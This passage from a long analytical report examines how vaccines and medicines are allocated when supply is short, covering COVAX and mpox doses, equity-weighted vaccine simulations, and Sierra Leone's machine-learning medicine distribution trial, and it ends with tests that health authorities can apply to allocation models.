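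| Rule | Doses to the three places | Disadvantaged people vaccinated | Others vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 700, 700 and 700 | 54% | 86% |
| Access-aware | 280, 820 and 1,000 | 77% | 63% |

The access-aware split in this example does not depend on *η*, which is useful because an authority seldom knows the size of the access gap. Andrews and colleagues found the same stability when they applied the method to American states and counties.

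The drawback is that poor people in well-off areas receive fewer doses. In the first area, the share of disadvantaged residents with a dose drops from 39% to 16%. California's mixed ZIP codes have a milder form of the same problem. When the researchers limited only the total supply that could be moved, the method typically sent nothing to the least vulnerable counties. Limiting how much each area's share could change avoided this but reduced disparity less.

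The model has some support from data across counties in four states, where vaccination rates at the end of 2021 were generally lower in counties with a higher share of vulnerable residents. But differences in willingness to be vaccinated could produce the same pattern, and sending more doses would not reduce those differences. Mobile clinics and walk-in appointments address the access gap directly, without taking doses from anyone.

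### COVAX and mpox

COVAX, the international COVID-19 vaccine scheme, also started with population. Under WHO's plan, countries were to receive doses at a similar pace until each had enough for 20% of its people. Only then would each country's vulnerability and the threat from the virus affect its share. Despite Emanuel and Persad's objection, population shares had an advantage over case counts, which would have made countries that tested little look healthier than they were.

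Population figures were not always reliable either. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had not held a census since 1984. Satellite images can help estimate an area's population, but they do not show who needs a vaccine.

Equal shares also ignore the doses countries already have. Suppose two countries have 10 million people each, and the first has bought enough vaccine for 60% of its population. If an agency has doses for 2 million people and splits them equally, coverage becomes 70% in the first country and 10% in the second. If the agency counted the earlier purchases, it would send all its doses to the second country and raise coverage there to 20%. In late 2021, COVAX began to take doses from other sources into account.

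When WHO and its partners divided their first joint supply of mpox vaccine for Africa in November 2024, infections were concentrated in a few countries, so allocating doses by population would have made little sense. Most doses went to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which also had most of the continent's confirmed cases. But laboratories never tested many suspected cases, so confirmed cases were a poor guide to where the disease was most common within a country.

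Counts of suspected mpox cases can be too high, because chickenpox and other rashes can look like mpox. For example, two provinces might each have 1,000 suspected cases. The first tests 800 people and finds that 400 have mpox, and the second tests 200 and finds that 140 have it.

| Count used | First province | Second province | Second province's share of doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | 400 | 140 | 26% |
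| Suspected cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Estimate, if untested people have mpox as often as tested people | 500 | 700 | 58% |
| Estimate, if untested people have it half as often | 450 | 420 | 48% |

The last row allows for the possibility that doctors sent only the clearest cases for testing. Even then, the second province should get nearly twice the share it would get based on confirmed cases. Testing a random sample of the untested patients would show which estimate is closer to the truth.

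### Optimising for infections and equity together

All the formulas so far fix the weights in advance. Another approach is to simulate an epidemic and search for the allocation with the best results. *Models and Algorithms for Balancing Efficiency and Equity in Vaccine Allocation* (Keithley, Bonner and Pemmaraju, 2025) does this for Johnson County, Iowa. It uses census surveys to build an artificial population of 145,984 people linked by 920,034 contacts at home, school and work. It then raises the simulated risk of infection in areas with high scores on the Social Vulnerability Index, or the simulated risk of severe illness in areas far from hospitals.

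Their first method chooses an allocation *x* to maximise

*g*(*x*) − *α* × *d*(*x*)

within the number of doses available. Here *g* is the share of infections that the vaccines prevent, and *α* sets how much weight to give to disparity. The disparity *d* is the infection rate in a protected group divided by the rate among everyone else, and any ratio below 1 counts as 1. A second method sets a minimum for infections prevented and then minimises a mix of disparity and doses used.

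The software sends one shipment at a time to whichever area would gain most from it. Keithley and colleagues offer no guarantee of how close either method comes to the best possible result. This kind of search is proven to achieve at least about 63% of the best possible result when returns diminish, meaning each extra shipment adds less than the one before, but adding the disparity term breaks that pattern. When they compared the one-at-a-time search with a slower one that tries many random changes, the one-at-a-time search did about as well or better.

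In the simulations, when the protected group was people in the most vulnerable areas and doses covered 5% of the population, ignoring disparity left that group with an infection rate 40% above everyone else's. Taking disparity into account removed the gap, and it raised overall infections by at most 3% at any level of supply. When the protected group was essential workers, giving disparity a strong weight also reduced total infections, presumably because these workers have more contacts and spread the virus more often.

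The researchers also ran a test that matters most for places with uneven records. They had the software plan with a disease model that left out the higher risk in vulnerable areas, then measured the results in the model that included it. The software had instructions to reduce disparity, but the data it planned with showed none. The protected group's infection rate reached about three times that of everyone else, and the gap widened as supply grew.

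The small trade-off for equity is less certain than it looks, because the researchers chose how much vulnerability raises risk and assumed that every dose is accepted and protects completely. They also studied only one county, which has a large university and a young population. In one experiment, people over 65 and essential workers were five times as likely as others in their area to get a dose. This protected the workers so well that changing the weight on disparity made little difference. A county that can identify such workers may need only a simple formula to divide doses between areas.

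Few vaccine models examine these questions. The review by Rumpler and Lipsitch includes 12 papers with subgroup results, but only 6 came from the database search, or 2.4% of the papers it returned. The search terms favoured papers about equity or particular groups, so the share among all vaccine models may be even lower. The reviewers point out that most modellers could report such results with little extra work, since COVID-19 models usually divide the population by age. They recommend publishing the number of doses and the number of deaths or cases in each group, so that readers can judge an allocation by their own idea of fairness.

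## Forecasting medicine demand in Sierra Leone

The government of Sierra Leone has used a learned allocation model to distribute real medicines, whereas Keithley and colleagues tested their vaccine allocations on a simulated county. The government introduced the model in stages, so researchers could measure its effect. Chung and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania and the Sierra Leonean government, built the system and described it in *Nature* in 2026.

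Since 2010, Sierra Leone has offered free care and medicines to pregnant women and children under five. Once a quarter, the National Medical Supplies Agency sends 70 to 100 free products to more than 1,000 public facilities in 16 districts. It has little control over how much it can send. According to *Optimizing Health Supply Chains in LMICs with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Chung, 2024), international donors provide 70% to 80% of the supply, and the amounts vary greatly. In 2022 and 2023, the standard deviation of the zinc sulphate supply (13.4 million units) was larger than its average (12.8 million).

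### The spreadsheet and its records

Before the new system, each facility requested a quantity based on its average consumption over the previous three months. Agency staff then used a spreadsheet to divide the national stock of each product. They typically set aside 70% for the district stores that supply clinics and health centres, 15% for district hospitals and 15% for hospitals in the Western Area, around the capital. Each district's share of the 70% depended on its population, poverty and requests. A district with a 10% share, for example, received 7% of the national stock. District pharmacists divided this among their facilities and often changed the spreadsheet's figures because they thought these did not match need.

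A three-month average lags behind the seasons because orders for the rainy months are based on consumption in dry ones. When time was short, staff sometimes reused the previous quarter's requests. Bastani and colleagues report that 42% of the facilities' needs went unmet in early 2022. Yet in Tonkolili district, 22% of facilities with stock had more than they needed that quarter, while 10% of those that had previously run out were still short.

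The only digital record of local demand was the monthly consumption figures that facilities enter in DHIS2. Usable data began in January 2020, so for the mid-2023 allocation the researchers had at most 37 monthly observations for each product at each facility. About 40% of these figures were missing, often in poorer areas with too few staff, so the data were not missing at random.

### Cleaning the data

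The software first removes records that look unreliable. For each product and month, a facility's figures should satisfy

closing balance = opening balance + received − dispensed + adjustment or loss

If they don't, the software drops the record. It also drops records in which every quantity is zero, because staff probably left the default values in place. It excludes the highest and lowest 5% of values, as well as months with a stockout, because consumption in those months understates demand.

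Each of these steps can remove good information. A clinic that had no oral rehydration salts all month and received none would correctly report all zeros. A cholera outbreak could push consumption into the top 5%. Dropping stockout months can remove the busiest season, as in the earlier antimalarial example. To reduce that last problem, Chung and colleagues use an estimate based on population.

### One model for all facilities

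A model trained on 37 months of data or fewer from a single clinic is unlikely to learn seasonal patterns. The researchers instead used multi-task learning, which trains one model on many related forecasting problems. One model covers medicines at every facility, and another covers supplies such as gloves and syringes. The training data include 62 products, which would give the two models about 2.4 million monthly entries in total if none were missing.

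Each model is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. A tree sorts records with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the facility is a hospital or the month is before June. The inputs include the product, the month, the facility's type, location and average consumption over the past one to six months, and the average consumption across all facilities. If rural clinics with good records use more antimalarials in the rainy season, the model can predict the same rise at a rural clinic with no rainy-season records. On past data, random forests made smaller errors than neural networks, a form of linear regression and the three-month average.

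This borrowing helps only if the clinics resemble each other. *Behind the Paper*, a first-person essay about the project, says that the lowest-quality data often came from the areas with the fewest resources, where demand might follow different patterns. The researchers saw this as a threat to equity, so they added the population estimate.

The model also forecasts how much demand might vary. It bases this forecast only on the facility's own history with the product, so the forecast is less reliable for clinics with few records.

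### A population estimate for clinics with poor records

The population estimate needs no consumption records from the clinic itself. The researchers built it in four steps:

1. They collected the coordinates of every public health facility.
2. They used satellite images of vegetation around each facility to find areas with signs of human activity.
3. They calculated travel times from those areas to the facilities and assigned each area to the facility that people could reach fastest.
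4. They added up the people in each catchment area, using population estimates for squares of 100 by 100 metres.

Expected demand is then

*r* × *C* × *p*

where *p* is the catchment population, *r* is the share who are women or young children, taken from the 2015 census, and *C* is the average consumption of the product per eligible person. For example, a clinic with a catchment of 6,000 people, 40% of them eligible, and average use of 0.05 packets per eligible person would have an expected demand of 120 packets.

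The software adds one such artificial record for each facility and month, then trains the random forest on the real and artificial records together. Statisticians use the term "catalytic prior" for artificial data generated from a simple model to stabilize a more complex one.

The fewer records a clinic has, the closer its forecast is to the population estimate. As a rough example, suppose two clinics both have a population estimate of 120 packets and average recorded use of 60, but one has 30 usable months of records and the other has 3. If each of 37 artificial records counts a quarter as much as a real one, a weighted average gives about 74 packets for the first clinic and 105 for the second.

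Past stockouts still affect *C*, because it comes from recorded consumption. But the same *C* applies everywhere, so a value that is too low reduces all the population estimates by the same proportion and doesn't favour one clinic over another. Errors in the catchment populations harm fairness more. The method assumes that people use the facility they can reach fastest, but the earlier field visit showed that some bypass unreliable small clinics.

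### Accuracy where clinics may run short

Decision-aware learning trains the forecast to be most accurate where errors affect the allocation's results, whereas an ordinary model is trained to be equally accurate for every clinic. A 20-unit forecast error could mean 20 more units of unmet demand at a clinic that is running out, but it does no harm at a clinic with hundreds to spare.

The researchers first train an ordinary model and calculate the allocation it would produce. They then train the model again to minimise the sum of

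weight × (forecast − recorded demand)²

over all observations. The weight is a constant *c* for a clinic with enough stock under the first allocation, and *c* + 1 for a clinic that would be short.

They derived this weight by working out how a small change in one forecast would affect total unmet demand. If *N* clinics are receiving stock and demand is equally variable at each, raising one clinic's forecast by one unit raises its allocation by 1 − 1/*N* and lowers every other clinic's allocation by 1/*N*. Extra stock reduces unmet demand only at a clinic that would otherwise run short. The formula is an approximation, but it works with any standard model that accepts weighted data.

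The weights have the same weakness as the consumption data. If a clinic's records understate demand, the clinic may appear to have enough stock, and its observations then get the lower weight.

### Dividing the stock

For each product, the software draws *K* possible sets of demand figures from the forecasts and chooses the allocations that minimise average total unmet demand:

(1/*K*) Σₖ Σₙ max(*d*ₙₖ − *a*ₙ − *s*ₙ, 0)

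Here *d*ₙₖ is demand at clinic *n* in the *k*th set, *a*ₙ is the quantity sent to the clinic and *s*ₙ is the stock it already has. Allocations cannot be negative, and their total cannot exceed the national stock.

The earlier example of two clinics with known demand showed that many different splits can have the same total shortfall. When demand is uncertain, one split has the lowest expected total shortfall, but it doesn't necessarily give more to the clinic with poor records. Suppose two clinics with no stock each expect to need 100 units, and the agency has 160. Demand follows a bell curve at both, with a standard deviation of 10 at the steady clinic and 40 at the erratic one.

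| Rule | Units to steady and erratic clinics | Expected unmet demand at each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise total unmet demand | 92 and 68 | 9 and 37 | 46.0 |
| Equal split | 80 and 80 | 20 and 28 | 48.0 |
| Minimise the total, but send each clinic at least 75 | 85 and 75 | 15 and 31 | 46.8 |

The rule that minimises total unmet demand gives less to the erratic clinic because demand there is more likely to be very low, so some of its stock might go unused. With 240 units, the pattern reverses and the erratic clinic gets 132. If the apparent variation comes from careless entries rather than real changes in patient demand, that clinic will get less medicine whenever supply is short because its records are poor. A minimum for each clinic would be easy to add to the calculation, and in this example it would increase unmet demand by less than one unit.

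According to Bastani and colleagues, the agency's policy had already set a minimum for each facility, based on its request, type and catchment population. It also set a maximum based on past consumption, which could carry old shortages forward. The published formula includes neither limit.

Once the software has set the quantities, it matches them to batches in the warehouses. It assigns stock close to its expiry date to busy facilities, which are more likely to use it in time. District pharmacists review the allocations and can change them. The districts still have to deliver the medicine, and Concern Worldwide's *Last-mile Health Supply Chains in Sierra Leone* describes how poor roads, long distances, heavy rain and weak coordination delay supplies to remote facilities.

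### Results on past data

Before the trial, the researchers compared the system with other methods on past data that they had not used for training. They set the supply of each product at a fairly low level, the 25th percentile of past quarters. The table gives the percentage by which the system cut unmet demand relative to each alternative, and what this implies if the system's own unmet demand counts as 1:

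| Alternative | Reduction achieved by the system | Implied unmet demand (system = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same system without decision-aware weights | 5% | 1.05 |
| Division by eligible population | 27% | 1.4 |
| Separate demand distribution for each facility and product | 82% | 5.6 |
| Three-month average | 88% | 8.3 |
| An existing decision-aware method | 92% | 12.5 |
| The agency's spreadsheet | 98% | 50 |

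Dividing stock by population would, by these figures, have removed about 97% of the spreadsheet's unmet demand without any forecast for individual clinics. This rule shares stock among Sierra Leone's 190 chiefdoms according to their numbers of women and children, then gives every facility in a chiefdom the same amount. The trial compared the new system only with the spreadsheet, so it did not measure how much of the benefit the population rule would have achieved.

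The test on past data also uses recorded consumption as the measure of true demand, so it favours methods that predict what clinics dispensed. A method that correctly sent more to a clinic whose need exceeded its recorded consumption would not score better for doing so.

### The trial in five districts

In May 2023, the government used a random schedule to choose five of the 16 districts for the new system: Tonkolili, Falaba, Karene, Kono and Pujehun. The agency had already fixed the supply for the other 11 districts and allocated it by its usual method. The new system divided the remaining stock among facilities in the five chosen districts. Clinics in Falaba and Tonkolili received their deliveries by mid-July, and those in the other three districts by the end of the month, after delays caused by the presidential election. District staff mostly followed the system's recommendations, with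 agreement ranging from 89% in Pujehun to 100% in Tonkolili.

Local officials had worried that the tool would replace them or that they would be blamed for its mistakes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Chung spent weeks training them in Freetown and designed the tool to resemble the spreadsheets they already used.

The researchers compared 312 facilities in the five districts with 746 elsewhere from the third quarter of 2022 through the third quarter of 2023. Their method, synthetic difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. It gives more weight to facilities elsewhere whose earlier trends matched those in the five districts, and to the earlier quarters most similar to the later ones.

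The study used consumption as its outcome because clinics keep no record of the patients they turn away. If need is fixed and clinics don't waste medicine, each extra unit that patients receive reduces unmet demand by one unit. The researchers looked for signs that clinics handed out less when stock was low or more when it was plentiful. They found none, but their estimates were imprecise.

Consumption was 19% higher than it would have been without the system, with a 95% margin of about 4% to 34%. The paper's text describes the result as significant at the 1% level, but its table gives the 5% level, which fits the published standard error. Other methods gave similar results:

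| Analysis | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 19% |
| Ordinary difference-in-differences | 21% |
| Only facilities within 5, 10 or 15 km of a border between the two groups of districts | 25%, 30% and 21% |
| Comparison with products allocated by another method | 18% |
| Missing values filled in by three methods | 15%, 21% and 27% |
| Interchangeable products counted together | 18% or 20% |
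| Allowance for possible changes in dispensing | 16% |

About 25 products stayed under existing allocation methods, so the researchers could compare them with products in the new system at the same facilities. This comparison is especially useful because if staff had just begun to keep better records of everything, consumption of both sets would have risen. The analysis also covers the national rollout that began in the third quarter of 2023.

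### How much more medicine is 19%?

The trial covered 36 products, from paracetamol tablets to syringes, so the researchers put consumption on a common scale. For each product, they subtracted average consumption from a facility's consumption and divided by the standard deviation. They then averaged these scores across the products available at the facility. The system raised the average score by 0.116. The 19% is this rise divided by the score of about 0.6 that the facilities would have had without the system.

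Zero on this scale means average consumption, so a score that is 19% higher does not necessarily mean 19% more medicine. In the paper's analysis of how closely districts followed the recommendations, the researchers converted an almost identical effect of 0.115 into actual quantities and reported 37%. They multiplied the effect by each product's standard deviation, divided by that product's average consumption and averaged the results over all products.

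If the effect on the score was the same for every product, the same calculation converts 0.116 into a rise in consumption of about 18% for oral rehydration salts and 51% for oxytocin, a drug used against severe bleeding after childbirth. The conversion affects the estimated size of the increase but not the evidence that consumption rose.

Either percentage is hard to reconcile with the 98% reduction in the test on past data. If 42% of need was unmet at the start, a 19% rise in consumption would lower that share to about 31%, and a 37% rise would lower it to about 21%. The system would have removed between a quarter and a half of unmet need.

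### Missing records and stockouts

Before the trial, 10 of the 36 products were missing at least 90% of their consumption records in the control districts. The gaps changed during the trial. Afterwards, 68% of records for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin were missing in the control districts, compared with 22% in the five treated districts. For povidone iodine, a disinfectant, 6% were missing in the control districts and 20% in the treated districts.

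Such differences could distort the result because the outcome averages only the products with usable records. If a clinic starts to report a product that it uses heavily, its average score rises even if no patient receives more. Records with zeros throughout cause a similar problem, because a clinic that had none of a medicine all quarter is left out of that product's average instead of lowering it.

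Chung and colleagues tested whether missing records could explain the result. The system had no significant effect on the overall share of missing records. When they used only products whose missing rates did not differ significantly between the groups during the trial, consumption still rose by 18%. The increase also remained clear when they filled in missing values. Missing records are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though the estimated increase ranges from 15% to 27% depending on how the researchers handle the gaps.

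Stockouts fell by an estimated 4.6%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers respond that the system does not aim to reduce the number of stockouts, which the two-clinic example showed to be a poor goal. Even so, patients in the treated districts may have been nearly as likely as before to find a product out of stock.

### Five districts or 312 facilities

The researchers calculated the standard error as if each facility provided separate evidence. But the government assigned treatment by district, and facilities in the same district share pharmacists, trucks and outbreaks. A late delivery or a malaria surge in one treated district could affect dozens of clinics at once.

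With about 66 facilities per district, even a correlation of 0.02 between changes in consumption at facilities in the same district would make the standard error about 1.5 times as large, or 0.07 instead of 0.046, and the main result would no longer be statistically significant. A better test would repeat the analysis for all 4,368 ways of choosing five districts from 16 and see how often chance alone produces a difference this large. The paper does not report such a test. Comparing facilities on either side of a border reduces the influence of local conditions, but it does not increase the number of treated districts.

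With so few districts, random assignment was also less likely to produce comparable groups. The researchers found no statistically detectable differences between the two groups beforehand, but tests comparing five districts with 11 can easily miss large differences. All of Freetown was in the control group.

A bigger delivery could also raise consumption, regardless of how staff divided it. The agency fixed the control districts' supply in advance, so the new system could not take stock from them. But the paper's tables do not compare how much the two groups received, and the five districts may have received more than usual from the remaining stock. The researchers' public dataset, *Data from* (2026), includes deliveries to each facility, so other researchers could check this and run the test on districts.

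### Which facilities gained

Chung and colleagues conclude that the system made allocation fairer. They point mainly to a 32% rise in consumption at "under-served" facilities, and also to gains in rural areas:

| Facilities | Share of observations | Effect on score | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-served | 77% | 0.182 | 32% |
| Rural | 92% | 0.107 | 19% |
| Urban | 8% | 0.291 | 24% (not significant) |
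| Large | 20% | 0.368 | 36% |
| Small | 80% | 0.052 | 10% (not significant) |

Under-served facilities account for 4,055 of the 5,290 observations because any facility that recorded at least one stockout between 2020 and the start of the trial counts as under-served. Knowledge at Wharton describes these facilities as serving poorer, more remote people and suffering chronic stockouts, which is much more than the definition requires. A clinic that seldom filed reports might have no recorded stockouts and count as well served, even if it often ran out of medicines.

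The paper gives no result for the remaining 23% of facilities. The average effect was 0.116 overall and 0.182 in the under-served group, which implies an effect of about −0.10 in the rest. This estimate is rough because the researchers built a new comparison group for each analysis, but the same arithmetic applied to large and small facilities reproduces the overall effect. Consumption may therefore have fallen at facilities with no recorded stockouts. That could be a reasonable transfer from well-supplied clinics or a loss at clinics with poor records, and the published groups don't show which.

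The rural result adds little to the overall result, since 92% of observations are rural and the rural increase matches the overall figure. The estimate for urban facilities was higher but very uncertain. The results therefore don't show that rural patients gained more than urban ones.

Large facilities (hospitals and community health centres) make up a fifth of the observations but account for nearly two-thirds of the total effect. The agency wanted to prioritize them because they provide more reliable care. According to the essay on the project, the researchers had considered putting rural clinics first, but their field visits changed their minds. The policy makes sense for people who can travel to a large facility. Those who can't may have gained little, although the estimate for small facilities is too uncertain to rule out a worthwhile increase.

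None of these comparisons directly tests whether the system helped clinics with poor records. To test that, the researchers would have to group facilities by how complete their data were before the trial, and compare forecasts with and without the population estimate, the part meant to protect such clinics. The test on past data removed only the decision-aware weights, and the trial introduced all the parts together.

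Better statistics could not fully solve the problem, because the forecasts and the measure of success both used data from DHIS2, which leaves out women who never reached a clinic. Household interviews in the five districts could have shown whether more women and children got the medicines they needed.

Two of the estimates are also lower than in an earlier draft, *Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning*. The estimated increase went from 44% to 32% at under-served facilities, and from 48% to 18% in the comparison with other products. The main estimate stayed at 19%. The draft described 45 products instead of 36, which may explain part of the change.

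No independent team appears to have published a re-analysis, and much of the public discussion comes from the University of Pennsylvania. CHIBE, a research centre at the university, repeats the 32% figure and the conclusion about fairness in *AI tool helps get needed medicine throughout Sierra Leone* without defining "under-served".

The government now owns the system and uses it nationwide for more than 70 products, including some that were not among the 36 in the trial, such as antimalarials and tetanus vaccines. Running it costs $30 a month in server fees. The researchers estimate a cost of $5.24 per year of healthy life gained, but this counts only the server, not development, training or fieldwork. At that price, the system would be worth keeping even if it raised consumption by much less than 19%. But it can only divide what donors send, and in the last quarter of 2023 the agency had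 too little stock to make any allocation at all.

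## Tests before a model guides distribution

Sierra Leone's government tested its system on past data and in five districts before using it nationwide. A health authority can also look for faults before distributing any medicine, and keep looking after launch. The seven tests below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so an authority that finds a serious fault early can stop before spending much.

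| Test | What it needs | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Audit of absent people | A population count from outside the health records | Groups or places with too few records | Wrong or thin records of people on file |
| 2. Check of the target | An independent measure of need in a random sample | A proxy that understates one group's need | Need that the second measure also misses |
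| 3. Error rates at the cut-off | Enough people in need from each group, and a supply forecast | Groups that the allocation reaches less often | The cause of a gap, and gaps in small groups |
| 4. Deleted entries | Full records and a realistic pattern of gaps | Ranks that fall only because data are missing | Illness that nobody diagnosed |
| 5. Dry run | A current list and the real number of doses | Mistakes in the rule, and models no better than a simple one | Problems with delivery |
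| 6. Random order of introduction | Many places and a reliable outcome | Harm or lack of benefit in practice | Slow effects, and effects on small groups |
| 7. Monitoring | Regular data, spare doses and a fallback rule | Faults that appear later | People who are not in the data and never appeal |

### Who is absent, and what the target measures

The audit compares the number of people on file with the number who live in each area. Where the census is out of date, auditors can estimate the population from two overlapping lists. Suppose a clinic's register includes 600 children from a settlement. A survey team visits homes at random and lists 200 children, of whom 90 are on the register. The register then covers about 45% of the children, which implies a total of 600/0.45, or about 1,333. This assumes that the team was as likely to find an unregistered child as a registered one. If families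 who avoid clinics also avoid surveyors, the true total is higher.

The second test checks whether people with the same score have the same need. Obermeyer's team did this by comparing the illnesses of Black and white patients who had similar scores from the care-management model. An authority could use blood tests, death registers or a household survey to measure need. The sample must include people with low scores, because testing only those the model selected would miss the people it wrongly passed over. A ministry that divides stock can apply the same test to places by surveying the catchment areas of clinics with high and low forecasts.

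### Error rates at the real cut-off

The true positive rate depends on supply, so the authority should calculate the rate for the number of doses it expects and again for a smaller delivery. It should use the sample from the target check, rather than recorded diagnoses, as its list of people in need.

The main obstacle is sample size. If a group has 50 people in need and the allocation reaches 30 of them, the 95% interval is

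60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 60% ± 14 points

or about 46% to 74%. Narrowing it takes many more people, especially when need is rare:

| People in need in the group | 95% interval around 60% | People to assess if 2% are in need |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% to 74% | 2,500 |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 50,000 |

Comparing two groups is harder still, because an authority needs about 390 people in need from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 50%. A finding of "no significant difference" between two groups of 50 is therefore weak evidence of equality. A better test sets the largest acceptable gap in advance, say 10 points, and requires the whole interval for the gap to lie within that limit. With 50 people in need per group, the margin on the gap is about 19 points, so the model would fail this test even if it reached both groups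 equally often. The authority then has to collect more data on the small group or state that it doesn't know whether the gap is acceptable.

A clear gap between groups in the share of cases missed may come from missing records or from a real difference in how risk varies within each group. In the lung cancer data that Coots and colleagues examined, screening everyone with a risk above 2% would miss 44% of the Hispanic people who had the disease but only 10% of the Black people who had it. Missing about 15% in every group would require cut-offs ranging from 1.1% for Hispanic people to 2.3% for Black people, so some people at low risk would be scanned. An authority should find out the cause of the gap before changing any cut-off.

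### Ranking people from different groups

Some models predict how soon an event such as a stroke or kidney failure will happen. Researchers often judge them by the concordance index, which is the chance that the model gave the higher risk to whichever of two people had the event first. An index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The index can include people who left the study early, as long as it is clear who in a pair had the event first.

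Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, split the index by group. If *R* is a person's risk score and *T* the time until the event, their measure is

xCI(A, B) = P(*R*ᵢ > *R*ⱼ | *T*ᵢ < *T*ⱼ, *i* in A, *j* in B)

The cross-group concordance index is the chance that the model ranks a person from group A above a person from group B when the person from group A has the event first. The usual check calculates the index separately within each group, which leaves out every comparison between groups, even though those comparisons determine who gets a scarce drug.

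The researchers trained three models to predict stroke within ten years, using three long-running American studies:

| Model | Two Black people | Two white people | Black person has the stroke first | White person has the stroke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Random survival forest | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Accelerated failure time | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

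The first two columns of results suggest that each model works about equally well for both groups. The last two show that when the white person was in more urgent need, the models often ranked the Black person higher. The overall index can hide this because it is an average weighted by the number of pairs, and there may be few pairs that a model gets wrong.

The measure also showed that removing a group label may not be enough to close the gap between groups. In data on 7,874 older people in Minnesota, a model that included sex scored 0.80 when a man died first and 0.43 when a woman did. When the model did not include sex, the scores were 0.64 and 0.63. The researchers then altered two blood measurements for every woman so that the results revealed a person's sex, and the gap returned, with scores of 0.77 and 0.46.

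The gap between groups is hard to interpret when their risks differ. Suppose everyone in A has a 20% risk and everyone in B a 10% risk. A model that reports exactly these risks always ranks the person from A higher, so it scores 1 when that person has the event first and 0 when the person from B does, even though it has made no error that better records would fix. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that how much a gap matters depends on context, and that the number of comparisons grows quickly, with 16 for four groups. Because the measure covers the whole ranking, not just the top, it suits a waiting list that moves every week. The true positive rate is more useful for a single delivery of known size.

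### Deleting entries on purpose

In the deletion test, analysts take patients with full records, delete entries to match the gaps in incomplete records, and score those patients again, leaving everyone else's records unchanged. In the earlier blood pressure example, deleting half the readings and replacing them with the average would halve the number of people who qualify, although nobody's health has changed.

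When analysts delete records to test a model, the pattern of deletions matters more than the number. Related items tend to go missing together, so analysts should remove a diabetes diagnosis along with the insulin prescriptions and follow-up tests. For clinic data, they should delete whole rainy seasons as well as random months, then compare the new forecast with what staff recorded. Sierra Leone's government could use this method to test whether the population estimate protects clinics that report little.

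With little extra work, analysts can also use the test to compare methods of handling blanks. They can run it with blanks treated as zeros, as high-risk defaults and as imputed values, and see which method changes people's priority least. But the test works by deleting recorded diagnoses, so it cannot measure the effect of missing diagnoses for a disease that doctors rarely look for in anyone.

### A dry run against simple rules

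A dry run uses real names and the real number of doses to go through every step short of sending invitations. Staff then read the resulting list. According to Ross and Brodwin, an email asking Stanford employees for their job, age and level of training might have been enough to expose the shortage of residents on its list. Staff should also check the people who rank unexpectedly high, since some of their records will contain impossible heights or weights.

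The authority should compare the model with simple rules for allocating the same doses, such as oldest first, equal shares per person and a lottery. A complex model that performs only slightly better than oldest first may not be worth the extra work, particularly if doctors have to correct thousands of records by hand.

As a minimum standard, no group should do worse under the model than it would in a lottery. If supply covers 20% of the population, a lottery reaches about 20% of the people in need in every group, so any group whose true positive rate under the model is below 20% would be better off with the lottery. In the earlier example of two groups with equal need and 100 doses, the model reached nobody in the poorly recorded group, while a lottery would have reached 5% of those at high risk. Few people would object to this standard, because it doesn't require equal results for every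 group.

### Introducing the model in random order

A government can seldom introduce a new system everywhere at once, since it has to train staff district by district. Choosing the order of districts by lot adds little expense and makes the rollout a randomized experiment. Evaluators can then use the districts still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the model.

A staged introduction can prove less when it covers few places. If a government randomly chooses three of six districts to go first, only 20 selections are possible, so even the most striking result could arise by chance one time in 20. Randomising clinics or subdistricts gives more units to compare, but neighbouring clinics may share patients and stock, so one clinic's gain may come at another's expense.

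As in Sierra Leone, the government should set the waiting districts' supply before the model allocates any doses or medicines. It should also publish how much each group received. If money allows, household surveys before and after the launch would provide an outcome measure that doesn't depend on clinic reports.

### Monitoring, appeals and a rule for stopping

Once a model guides supply, it can change the records it learns from. If staff notice that clinics reporting higher use receive more, they have a reason to report higher use. A clinic that receives too little may stop filing reports. The authority should therefore treat the share of missing entries in each group and area as an outcome and track it every month.

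Appeals can correct errors that don't show up in any statistic, as when English GPs added patients to the shielding list. They work only if people know their place in the queue and the authority reserves a few doses for those whose appeals succeed. A group may rarely appeal because its members are satisfied or because they have never heard of the procedure, so staff should compare appeals across groups and visit places where nobody appeals.

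A stopping rule is easier to follow if the authority writes it before the launch, and the authority can base it on the lottery standard. Suppose supply covers 30% of the population, and a survey finds 50 people in need in one group, of whom the model reached 6. The true positive rate is 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 24%. Since the whole interval is below the 30% a lottery would be expected to reach, the authority should switch to its fallback, such as age order or population shares, until it finds the cause. Results for small groups will seldom be this clear, so the rule should also allow staff to stop the model after a serious error in a single case.

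### Better prediction or more supply

If the tests show that a model misses many people in need, the authority can improve the model or try to serve more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two options. Their measure of success is the share of the worst-off whom a programme reaches, which is a true positive rate. They define the prediction-access ratio as

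ratio = (gain from more capacity)/(gain from better prediction)

More capacity is the better investment if its cost, divided by the cost of better prediction, is lower than this ratio.

They measure prediction by *R*², the share of the variation in need that the model explains. In their mathematical model, need and predictions follow bell curves. If a fifth of people are in need and there is supply for a fifth, the formula gives these results:

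| Variation explained at the start | Reached now | Reached if the model explains 10 points more | Reached with supply for 10% more of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| 25% | 44% | 49% | 58% |

Improving prediction helps more than adding supply when a model starts with no useful information. When the model already explains a quarter of the variation, the same improvement helps much less than extra supply. Better prediction becomes more valuable again only when the model is almost perfect and there is about enough supply for everyone in need. When supply is far below need, extra supply helps far more.

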